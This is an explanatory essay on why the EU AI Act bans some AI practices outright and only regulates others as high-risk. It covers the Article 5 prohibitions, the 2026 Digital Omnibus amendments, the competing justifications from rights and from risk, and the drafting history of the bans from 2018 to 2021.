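# Why the EU AI Act bans some AI practices and only regulates others

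## What the AI Act bans and what it only regulates

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for selling and using AI systems in the EU's 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages that run until August 2028. Most of it resembles older EU law on products such as lifts or toys, under which a manufacturer may sell a product after meeting certain requirements and documenting that it has done so. Article 5 instead lists practices that the Act prohibits, and no safeguard or certificate can make them lawful unless the article itself contains an exception.

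The Act's rules apply mainly to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own names, and deployers, such as employers or police forces, which use the systems under their own authority. Companies outside the EU must also comply if people in the EU use the output of their systems. The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses, or research on systems that have not yet reached the market.

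### Four levels of risk

The legislators sorted uses of AI by how dangerous they judged them to be. They gave their reasoning in recital 26, which Ebers quotes in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law; they guide interpretation but are not binding.) They reasoned that the rules should match the "intensity and scope" of the risks, so the law should ban some practices, set requirements for others and require transparency for a third group.

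Prohibited practices form the top level. High-risk systems are the next level, and a company may sell them only if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include biometrics, education, hiring, policing, border control and the courts. Some systems below that level carry only transparency duties. For example, the provider of an image generator must mark its output as artificial, and a company that runs a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, carries almost no obligations under the Act. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can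 do many different tasks and that other companies build into their products.

These levels apply far more to uses than to technologies. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of analyses by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, stresses that Article 5 refers to "practices", while the high-risk chapter refers to "systems". The same software can therefore be banned in one setting and only regulated in another.

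### The ten prohibited practices

Eight of the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added the other two when it amended the Act in July 2026, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. The Omnibus also postponed many of the Act's other duties. The table paraphrases the amended Article 5(1) as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

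| Point | Prohibited practice | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | 2 Feb 2025 |
| (b) | Exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of harm | 2 Feb 2025 |
| (ba) | Making realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent | 2 Dec 2026 |
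| (bb) | Making child sexual abuse material | 2 Dec 2026 |
| (c) | Social scoring: rating people over time by behaviour or personality, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting | 2 Feb 2025 |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 Feb 2025 |
| (e) | Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | 2 Feb 2025 |
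| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 Feb 2025 |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to deduce race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | 2 Feb 2025 |
| (h) | Live face recognition, or other real-time remote biometric identification, by police in public places, outside three permitted purposes | 2 Feb 2025 |

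Official counts of the prohibited practices vary slightly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts nine, presumably because it treats the two newest as one.

Nearly all of these entries forbid placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service, and using it. Point (h) forbids only the use, so a company may still sell live face recognition to a police force. A system is banned only if it meets every condition in an entry. One that misses a condition is usually high-risk, the next level down. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of credit scoring, which is high-risk when it does not meet every condition for prohibited social scoring. Most systems covered by an exception in Article 5 are also high-risk.

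### Emotion recognition at work and at a border

The AI Act uses the term "emotion recognition system" for software that reads people's feelings from their faces and voices. The definition also covers software that infers a person's intentions.

The ban in point (f) covers employers that use emotion recognition on their staff. *Prohibited practices*, by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for telecoms and other networks, gives the example of a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition. The European Commission gives an almost identical example of a high-risk use, except that the software detects anger in the voices of the call centre's customers.

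The AI Act also classes systems that assess travellers' credibility at a border as high-risk. In one worked example in the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, an airport officer interviews a traveller while a system analyses the traveller's verbal and non-verbal responses and gives the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator". Annex III covers this under "polygraphs or similar tools", and it also lists emotion recognition in general under biometrics. Both entries apply only if other EU or national law permits the use, so listing a use as high-risk does not in itself permit it.

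No amount of testing, consent or human supervision would make it lawful to sell the workplace product as it is. The company could only sell it for a medical or safety purpose, or change it to detect tiredness, which the Commission regards as a physical state and not an emotion. The border product can be sold if its provider runs a risk management system, controls the quality of its training data, writes technical documentation, keeps logs, designs the system so that a human can oversee it, and meets standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must demonstrate all this in a conformity assessment before the first sale. Among the uses in Annex III, biometric systems are the only ones for which that assessment can require an outside body, according to recital 43 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). After the sale,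 the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The border authority, as deployer, has its own duties, including assessing the effects on fundamental rights.

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is more than twice the maximum for most other breaches. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Eduverse's reproduction of the consolidated law, prohibited practices carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Most other breaches, including those of the high-risk rules, carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3%. For large companies the higher figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 700 million euros for a prohibited practice and 300 million for most other breaches. The 2026 amendments reduced the maximum fines for other breaches by "small mid-caps", companies somewhat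 too large to count as small or medium-sized, but didn't change those companies' maximum fines for prohibited practices.

The workplace ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. (For AI inside regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.) Border systems may get even longer. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, includes the transitional rules. A high-risk system already on the market before the deadline is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, but if it is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A credibility detector sold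 to a border force in 2027 could therefore run for about three years before the high-risk requirements apply to it, although data protection law applies throughout.

Sources differ on when authorities could first enforce the bans. The Future of Privacy Forum considers them enforceable from 2 August 2025, the deadline for member states to name their supervisory authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

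### How the law came about

The Commission drafts the proposal for an EU law of this kind. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, then each settle on their own version. Negotiators from all three institutions work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both formally approve that text. In the Council, this takes a qualified majority of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the law is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state.

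A prohibition can be added, narrowed or traded away at several points, and for most of the ten it is possible to tell at which point this happened. The main dates are listed below. Those from December 2022 to July 2024 come from European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs.

- **2018:** The Commission publishes an AI strategy in April and appoints a group of outside experts in June.
- **21 April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act, with four prohibited practices.
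- **6 December 2022:** The Council adopts its position.
- **14 June 2023:** Parliament adopts its position.
- **9 December 2023:** The negotiators reach agreement in the trilogue.
- **13 March and 21 May 2024:** Parliament, then the Council, approve the text; publication follows on 12 July.
- **2 February 2025:** The first eight prohibitions begin to apply.
- **November 2025:** The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, at first without any new prohibitions.
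- **13 March 2026:** The Council settles its position on the Omnibus, by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.
- **May 2026:** The negotiators agree on the Omnibus, now with two new prohibitions.
- **June 2026:** Parliament approves it by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release records; the Council follows on 29 June.
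- **27 July 2026:** The Omnibus enters into force.
- **2 December 2026:** The two new prohibitions begin to apply.

Legally, the Act is mostly an internal market law. The Bundesnetzagentur points out that most of the prohibitions rest on the EU's power to harmonise market rules, and only those on police use of biometrics and crime prediction rest on its power over data protection. This helps explain why the prohibitions repeatedly begin with "placing on the market", even though they cover practices the EU considers incompatible with its values.

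### The Commission's guidelines

On 4 February 2025, two days after the first prohibitions took effect, the Commission published guidelines on how to interpret them. The guidelines go through Article 5 point by point, with examples of what falls inside and outside each ban. Lawyers and national regulators rely heavily on them, and the German overview of the prohibitions takes its content from them. But the guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has acknowledged that it may have to revise them after later rulings.

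Point (f) bans AI systems that "infer emotions" at work and does not mention biometric data. In its guidelines, the Commission nevertheless reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. On that reading, a tool that gauges employees' mood from the wording of their emails is not banned. But an employer who buys one is relying on the Commission's opinion, and a court could apply the text literally and decide otherwise.

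### Why these practices and not others

The degree of risk alone does not easily explain why the Act treats the office and the border differently. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the workplace ban addresses an imbalance of power between the people who use the technology and the people it analyses. But the Commission describes people at borders as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities' decisions. An asylum seeker has, if anything, more to lose from a false reading than a call centre worker. Even so, as a contributor to the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog observes, the Act contains no prohibition specific to migration. Its general bans, such as the one on social scoring, still apply at the border.

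The legislators justify the bans by appeal to fundamental rights. As García Majado (2025) summarises their reasoning in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, the prohibited practices are those that nobody can use without putting the Union's fundamental rights and values at risk. If that is the real criterion, safeguards should be ineffective for the banned practices but effective for similar practices that are only regulated. Any exception for police or for safety would also need to be explained.

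Evidence of harm might also explain why the Act bans some practices and only regulates others. If so, there should be documented harm, or at least documented failure, behind each ban, and less of it behind the uses that were not banned. Legislators did cite such doubts about emotion recognition in recital 44, which says that people express feelings differently across cultures and situations and that the systems are often unreliable, but these problems are not specific to offices.

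A more political explanation is that the bans depended on who stood to lose from them. Border agencies and police forces belong to the governments that vote in the Council, while few companies depend on tracking their employees' emotions. If so, prohibitions should be concentrated where opposition was weak or badly organised, and exceptions where it was strong.

Public scandal could matter more than any of these, at least for when a ban is adopted. In the recitals to the 2026 amendments, legislators referred to the spread of "nudification" apps and an "urgent need" for a prohibition. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal, but it became law about eight months later.

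Finally, some practices may be banned because they are easier to define. A company must be able to tell in advance whether a ban applies, and a court must be able to tell afterwards. This is easier when a ban is limited to workplaces or schools. But ease of definition cannot be the whole explanation, because the first item in Article 5 covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques, a much vaguer category.

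## Reasons for banning a practice rather than managing its risk

EU legislators defended the prohibitions in Article 5 by arguing that certain practices inherently violate people's rights and that these practices carry the greatest risks. Both arguments can support the same ban, but they require different evidence, and a legislator who relied on only one would probably ban a different set of practices.

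### Violations of rights

Recital 28 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states that AI can provide powerful new tools for manipulation, exploitation and social control. It calls for prohibiting such practices because they contradict values such as human dignity, freedom and equality, as well as the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

If a practice is wrong because of the idea behind it, better engineering cannot fix it. The digital rights organisation Access Now applied this reasoning to software that claims to infer political views from faces in its *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). It wrote, "I can change my political views, but I cannot change my face," and argued that the idea that biology fixes people's opinions denies them the capacity to form their own.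 It also argued that telling people about the software does not remove the harm, and that it does not matter whether the underlying research is sound.

Few rights are absolute under EU law. Article 52 of the Charter allows a law to limit a right if the limit is proportionate, meaning that it is necessary and genuinely serves a public interest or protects other people's rights. The limit must also respect the "essence" of the right, and no public interest can justify breaching it. The Court of Justice has applied both tests to surveillance. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it held that a law requiring telecoms companies to store records of who contacted whom left the essence of privacy intact, because the records did not reveal what people had said, but it struck the law down as disproportionate. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications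 breaches the essence of privacy.

The claim that no safeguard could make a practice acceptable is strongest when the practice breaches the essence of a right. The EU's data protection authorities made such a claim in a 2021 opinion quoted by Access Now. They objected to certain police systems that assess how likely a person is to offend, because police and courts would end up subordinating their own judgement to the system, "thereby objectifying the human being affected". Legislators eventually banned some of these systems and classed others as high-risk. A ban based on proportionality is less absolute, because legislators have weighed the interests on each side and could later weigh them differently.

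### Risks too great to manage

The risk argument starts from the Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) relates the Act's risk levels to standard strategies of risk management. With a ban, society avoids a risk altogether. The requirements for high-risk systems reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level, and where the Act imposes no requirements, society accepts the risk.

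On this view, a ban is justified only if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough at a reasonable cost. If someone invented a reliable safeguard, legislators should therefore move the practice down to the high-risk level.

Campaigners gave different reasons for banning emotion recognition. EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), a submission by a network of 45 digital rights groups, called for a full ban because of flaws that "no amount of improvements to accuracy or performance can ever fix". In the same month Access Now, itself a member of EDRi, also asked for a full ban, but partly because the technology did not work. It was willing to add exceptions later if scientists proved that some systems worked and did not undermine fundamental rights. An accurate emotion detector would therefore weaken Access Now's case for a ban but not EDRi's.

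It is not obvious how to measure the severity of a rights violation. Gasiola and colleagues think measurement is compatible with fundamental rights, provided that it informs a legal judgement and does not replace it, though they note that one could argue that putting a value on such a right is inherently contradictory. They found that the EU had presented no specific method for calculating risk, either in the 2021 impact assessment or in the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Outsiders therefore cannot check the calculation behind the legislators' conclusion that a risk is "unacceptable".

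### The official tests

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need changing (European Commission, *Article 112*). The Commission published its first assessment in May 2026. For high-risk uses, it could apply the criteria in Article 7. The Act contains no such criteria for prohibitions, so the Commission had to infer them from the law's underlying rationale (European Commission, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). The table compares the two sets of criteria. Its high-risk column follows the text of Article 7 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*).

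| | Prohibited practices | High-risk uses in Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Where the test comes from | The Commission's reading of the Act's purpose | Article 7 of the Act |
| Conditions for an addition | The practice undermines EU values or Charter rights and is not on the list, and a gap remains despite other EU law | The use belongs to one of the eight areas in Annex III, and its risk is at least equal to that of uses already listed |
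| Do benefits count? | Not mentioned | Yes, as one of eleven criteria |
| Conditions for a removal | None stated | The use no longer poses significant risks, and removing it does not lower overall protection |
| Who decides | Parliament and the Council, through legislation | The Commission, through a delegated act |

The Commission decides whether a new use is high-risk by judging whether it is at least as risky as the uses legislators have already listed, so it does not have to set an absolute limit on acceptable risk. For example, it concluded that cameras detecting traffic offences did not pose as great a risk as the police systems in Annex III, mainly because traffic penalties are less intrusive than criminal ones. The eleven criteria for this comparison include how widely people use a system, whether a human can override it, whether those affected can opt out, and whether they are in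 a weaker position than the deployer. Under these criteria, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

The test for bans has no such benchmark. Both of its conditions must be met, and the Commission describes them as a minimum, so others may also apply. The requirement of a gap in existing law can count against a ban. When one member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems for developing malware, the Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the risks sufficiently.

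The Commission also considered whether the high-risk rules might be enough, although this is not part of either condition. Several respondents to its consultation wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. But those rules had not yet started to apply, so nobody could have collected evidence that they would fail or that they would work. The Commission made regulation the default by placing the burden of proof on those who wanted a ban.

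### Changing the lists

The Commission can change the high-risk list by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. It can do this only within the eight existing areas of Annex III. Adding a new area requires legislation, and so does any change to Article 5.

Campaigners objected to this difference as early as 2021. EDRi asked for a "democratic, inclusive and accessible process" for adding prohibitions, with written criteria for unacceptable risk. Access Now drafted some. It proposed banning any application of AI that met one of the following conditions:

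- Its intended purpose directly conflicts with fundamental rights, democracy or the rule of law, or fundamentally undermines them.
- It poses an unacceptable risk to them.
- Neither technical fixes nor legal safeguards, including the Act's own high-risk requirements, can mitigate the risk.
- The risk is likely to fall disproportionately on marginalised groups.
- The risk is so severe that even a low probability is intolerable.
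- It infringes an absolute right, meaning one that the law never allows anyone to limit, such as freedom from torture.

Access Now left open who should apply the criteria. It considered delegated acts by the Commission, with binding opinions from regulators, or decisions by an independent European AI board. It also expected companies to benefit, because they would know in advance which lines of development to avoid.

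Some of these criteria would have been useful, especially the one on safeguards, which addresses the main difference between a ban and regulation. Banning whatever poses an "unacceptable" risk would have settled little, because it leaves open what is unacceptable. And because meeting any one criterion would have been enough for a ban, the one on marginalised groups could have outlawed many systems that legislators meant to permit, such as credit scoring.

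The final Act includes neither the criteria nor the faster procedure. It seems right for elected politicians to vote on a new prohibition, because it can end a company's business and exposes violators to the Act's highest fines. EU law may require such a vote anyway, since the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves the "essential elements" of a law to the legislature, and a new prohibition is arguably one. These are reasonable grounds for not letting the Commission add bans by itself, but legislators could have adopted written criteria without giving up their vote.

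### Rules and standards

Legal economists offer an alternative to reasoning from dignity or the severity of harm. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished laws by when their content is decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers decide what is allowed before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver was going too fast.

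Rules take more work to write than standards because lawmakers must study the problem in advance, but they take less work to use because drivers don't have to guess what a court would think and courts don't have to work it out again in every case. A rule therefore tends to be worthwhile when many people face the same question, and a standard when cases are rare or differ a lot. But rules fit imperfectly. A speed limit stops some people from driving fast when it is safe, and lets others drive at the limit in thick fog.

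The workplace ban on emotion recognition has the advantages and drawbacks of a fixed rule. Any employer in the EU might consider buying such software, and the ban means that employers and labour inspectors do not have to investigate whether each product is fair and accurate. But it also blocks products that some employees might welcome, and it still allows a call centre to analyse its customers' voices for signs of emotion.

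Not every prohibition is a rule in this sense. The ban on untargeted scraping of face images is fairly close to one, but the ban on manipulation depends on whether a technique causes or is likely to cause "significant harm", which a company may learn only when an authority or a court rules on it. The Bundesnetzagentur describes the prohibited practices as inherently violating fundamental rights, but also advises that applying Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment. Bans can also differ in their level of detail, which *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats as separate from timing. The ban on live face recognition by police, for example, sets out permitted purposes, a list of offences and an authorisation procedure.

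The high-risk regime also mixes rules and standards. Annex III lists uses, and a company can usually tell whether its own use is included. But the duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level is a standard, and companies may struggle to apply it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, examined a similar duty in EU medical device law to reduce risks "as far as possible". When the Commission insisted that companies ignore costs, the bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that judgements about acceptable risk unavoidably involve values, and that regulators and the people affected should take part in them. The final AI Act limits the duty to what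 is technically feasible, but providers must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Whether to ban a practice or review each case also depends on how good the reviewers are. Suppose that companies submit systems of a certain kind for approval one at a time. If everyone obeys a ban, it produces neither benefits nor harms, so its value is zero. The average value of reviewing an application is then

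(1 − h)(1 − f)B − hmH − c

Here h is the share of applications that are harmful, f is the share of good uses that reviewers wrongly block, and m is the share of harmful uses they miss. B is the benefit of a good use, H is the harm from a harmful one, and c is the cost of a review.

Suppose that 20% of applications are for harmful uses (h = 0.2) and that reviewers wrongly reject 10% of the good ones (f = 0.1). Each good system approved brings a benefit of 1 (B = 1), each harmful one approved does 50 units of damage (H = 50), and each review costs 0.1 (c = 0.1). Out of 100 applications, reviewers approve 72 of the 80 good ones, for a benefit of 72, and the reviews cost 10. If the reviewers miss a fifth of the 20 harmful ones (m = 0.2), four reach the market and do 200 units of damage. The total is −138, or −1.38 per application, so a ban, which gives a total of zero, is better. If the reviewers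 miss only one in twenty (m = 0.05), one harmful system gets through, the total is +12, or +0.12 per application, and review is better. The two options are equal at a miss rate of about 6%. Approving everything without review is far worse than either, at −9.2 per application.

With these numbers, the decision depends on how well review works. If harmful uses did a tenth as much damage (H = 5), even the weaker reviewers would be worth having, at +0.42 per application. Making them stricter may not help, because they would probably block more good uses as well. If some companies ignored the ban, its value would no longer be zero.

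The formula also shows why a ban with exceptions can make sense. Suppose legislators exempt the most valuable uses, such as medical ones, so that nine out of ten of the remaining applications are harmful (h = 0.9). With the other numbers unchanged, review is no longer worthwhile even if the reviewers never miss a harmful use, because the few good uses left do not cover its cost. The rights argument is the extreme case. If every use of a system violates someone's rights, h equals 1, the benefits disappear from the formula, and review can only do damage or waste money. (Someone who takes this view may also refuse to put a number on H.)

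Nobody knows m for the AI Act, and there is reason to worry about it. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, and some providers can avoid the high-risk category by declaring that a listed system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose measurement methods that make their systems look safer than they are.

### Does the list follow either argument?

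A critic can object that Article 5 follows neither argument consistently. If the prohibited practices violate rights by their nature, the bans should have no exceptions for useful purposes and no minimum amount of harm. Yet legislators banned manipulation only where significant harm results or is likely, and they allowed police to use live face recognition in certain situations where, according to recital 33, the public interest "outweighs the risks". Access Now argued that such exceptions defeat the purpose of the ban. Once the cameras are in place and the police can switch the system on, people can no longer expect to be anonymous in public, even when it is off.

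The newest prohibitions are even harder to reconcile with a pure rights argument. In the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, legislators described non-consensual intimate images as sexual violence and abuse, and the systems that make them as a severe risk. But a provider whose system isn't intended for such images breaks the ban only if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly make them and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Such a provider can therefore comply with the ban by adding those safeguards.

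The risk argument does not fit the list of banned practices much better. Article 7 treats an imbalance of power and people's inability to opt out as signs of high risk. Both factors are at least as strong at a border as in an office, yet the Act bans emotion recognition in the office and not at the border.

Gasiola and colleagues give the best reply, arguing that the Act involves balancing throughout, in two steps. Legislators first weigh the potential harm to people's rights against the system's purpose, then choose the strategy that reduces the remaining risk without overburdening companies and authorities. The exceptions are part of this balancing. Emotion recognition intrudes just as deeply when an employer uses it for medical or safety reasons, but protecting people's physical integrity matters more than monitoring their mood. A similar argument could explain why border authorities may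 use it, since controlling a border is a public task.

This reply answers the objection that a ban with exceptions is incoherent. Under Article 52 of the Charter, whether an interference with a right is proportionate depends partly on its purpose, so a legislator can take rights seriously and still treat the same technology differently in different settings. The reply does much less to explain why the list contains these particular practices. Legislators did not publish how they weighed the competing interests, and if they could weigh them as they pleased, they could justify almost any list. The reply would be more convincing if they had explained why the public interest in border control outweighs an asylum seeker's interest in not having a machine judge their credibility, and why accuracy requirements and human oversight would be adequate protection at the border but not in an office.

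## How the first four bans were drafted, 2018 to 2021

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained four prohibitions, covering subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children, social scoring by public authorities, and live remote biometric identification by police in public places. Drafts, leaks and official assessments from the previous three years show how candidate bans were added and dropped.

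### The expert group's red lines

In June 2018 the Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies and investments. One member was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. His slide presentation *AI at the service of society* (2019) counts 52 experts, with 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. Half the group represented business if industry associations are included, according to *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members. The Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies, according to internal documents cited in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022).

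Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held several workshops and came up with candidates that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and systems that hide the fact that they are AI. After several meetings, the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry representatives had threatened to leave the group if the word stayed in.

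The list had lost its name by the end of 2018. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a law firm's commentary, mentions an early leaked draft with a list of "red lines", applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft that the group published on 18 December 2018, the heading was "critical concerns", and the members admitted that they had not agreed on how serious these were. According to Faegre Drinker's *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, the draft listed five concerns:

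- identification without consent
- covert AI systems
- mass scoring of citizens without consent, in breach of fundamental rights
- lethal autonomous weapons
- possible longer-term concerns, such as artificial consciousness or AI that improves itself without supervision

In the final guidelines of April 2019, the group wrote of "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

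This account comes mainly from Metzinger, who was on the losing side. But Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave Klöver and Fanta a similar version. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl did not comment. The drafts show that the list was replaced, but not who was responsible. According to Klöver and Fanta, the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi also threatened to leave, as companies had, if the guidelines kept a section on long-term risks, and the group cut that section to a footnote.

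Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of, although he also thought they were the best in the world. He wrote this in a newspaper commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, adding that only the next Commission could realistically draw convincing red lines.

The industry members' victory was limited, because the next Commission did draw some of the red lines. It later proposed partial bans on two of the five concerns in the December 2018 draft, covering scoring by public authorities and live identification by police in public. For covert AI, it proposed a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Autonomous weapons fell outside the law because they are a military use. The proposed prohibitions did not cover the longer-term concerns.

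### Support for a ban on mass scoring

The expert group published more than 100 policy recommendations in June 2019, and this time it did ask for a prohibition. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, an organisation that members of the group had founded, lists a ban on AI-enabled mass-scale scoring of individuals first among its highlights. The second item, on mass surveillance, is only a call for governments to "refrain" from it.

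Two members, Metzinger and Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, still publicly condemned the report, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now welcomed the proposed scoring ban and the calls for tighter limits on biometrics and for criteria for red lines. It objected mainly to the group's wish for companies and governments to adopt AI as quickly as possible.

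The group had dropped the phrase "red lines" a few months earlier, but it could probably agree to ban social scoring because a ban threatened hardly any of its members. The standard example was China's social credit system, and European companies were not selling anything like it to governments. By contrast, European police forces wanted facial recognition, and companies were already selling it.

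### The facial recognition moratorium

In January 2020, a draft of the Commission's White Paper on AI, a document that sets out policy ideas before legislation, leaked to the press. One option was to ban companies and authorities from using facial recognition in public places for three to five years, with exceptions for research and security, while regulators worked out how to assess and manage the risks. Even in the leaked draft, the Commission considered this too far-reaching and preferred to rely on existing data protection law.

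Instead of a moratorium, the White Paper of 19 February 2020 opened a discussion on which circumstances, "if any", might justify remote biometric identification in public. The European Commission later described this discussion in the *Impact Assessment* (2021) that accompanied the proposed AI Act. Two months after the White Paper, two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

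The moratorium was an unusual ban because it rested entirely on the risk argument. It would have ended once regulators knew how to manage the risks. By dropping it, the Commission gave up the chance to gather evidence before police forces bought facial recognition technology, but it did not decide whether the technology was acceptable in principle.

By then, the idea of permanently banning the most dangerous systems was also being discussed. In 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body, had proposed sorting AI into five levels by potential harm, with a full or partial ban for the top level. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) described this scale to the European Commission as one of several foreign and national models.

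More than 1,200 organisations and individuals responded to the public consultation on the White Paper. On remote biometric identification in public places, 28% wanted a general ban, 29% wanted EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used it, about 20% would allow it under certain conditions, and 6% thought no further rules were necessary. Among citizens, 55% wanted a ban, compared with about 30% of civil society organisations. Business respondents were more permissive, and 30% of them had no opinion. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures are weak evidence of what Europeans in general thought. Still, a partial ban was closer to the middle of the responses than either a full ban or no ban.

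Some of the governments that would later vote on the law in the Council also responded. France, Finland, Denmark and the Czech Republic wrote that public security might justify the technology under strict conditions.

### The letters and the leaked draft

The Commission's officials had planned four prohibitions by November 2020, when they sent a draft impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that checks the quality of such documents. The Board discussed the draft on 16 December and gave a negative opinion, which the Commission published as *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). Among other things, the Board wanted a "firm justification" for the choice of the four prohibited practices. It also asked the officials to consider alternatives, because policymakers needed to know about them before deciding.

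In January 2021 EDRi and more than 60 other organisations sent the Commission an open letter asking for bans on social scoring, predictive policing, individual risk assessments in criminal law, and the use of AI in border control and in allocating welfare benefits. In March, 116 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, with similar concerns about fundamental rights. The Commission later cited the open letter in support of its prohibitions. But the letter cannot be why the Commission decided to have prohibitions, since officials had sent four of them to the Board two months earlier.

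Those four may not have been final. A draft of the regulation that leaked in mid-April 2021, about a week before publication, also contained four prohibitions, but not the same four. The table paraphrases both versions.

| Subject | Leaked draft | Proposal of 21 April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Influencing people's behaviour, opinions or decisions to their detriment, for example through the design of a user interface | Distorting people's behaviour through subliminal techniques, with actual or likely physical or psychological harm |
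| Vulnerability | Using information or predictions about people to target their vulnerabilities or special circumstances, to their detriment | Exploiting the vulnerabilities of a specific group due to age or disability, with the same kind of harm |
| Surveillance | Indiscriminate monitoring or tracking of the whole population | No prohibition |
| Social scoring | General-purpose scoring by anyone | Scoring by public authorities or on their behalf |
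| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Allowed with prior authorisation | Prohibited, with three exceptions |
| Public security | An exemption for authorities | No general exemption |

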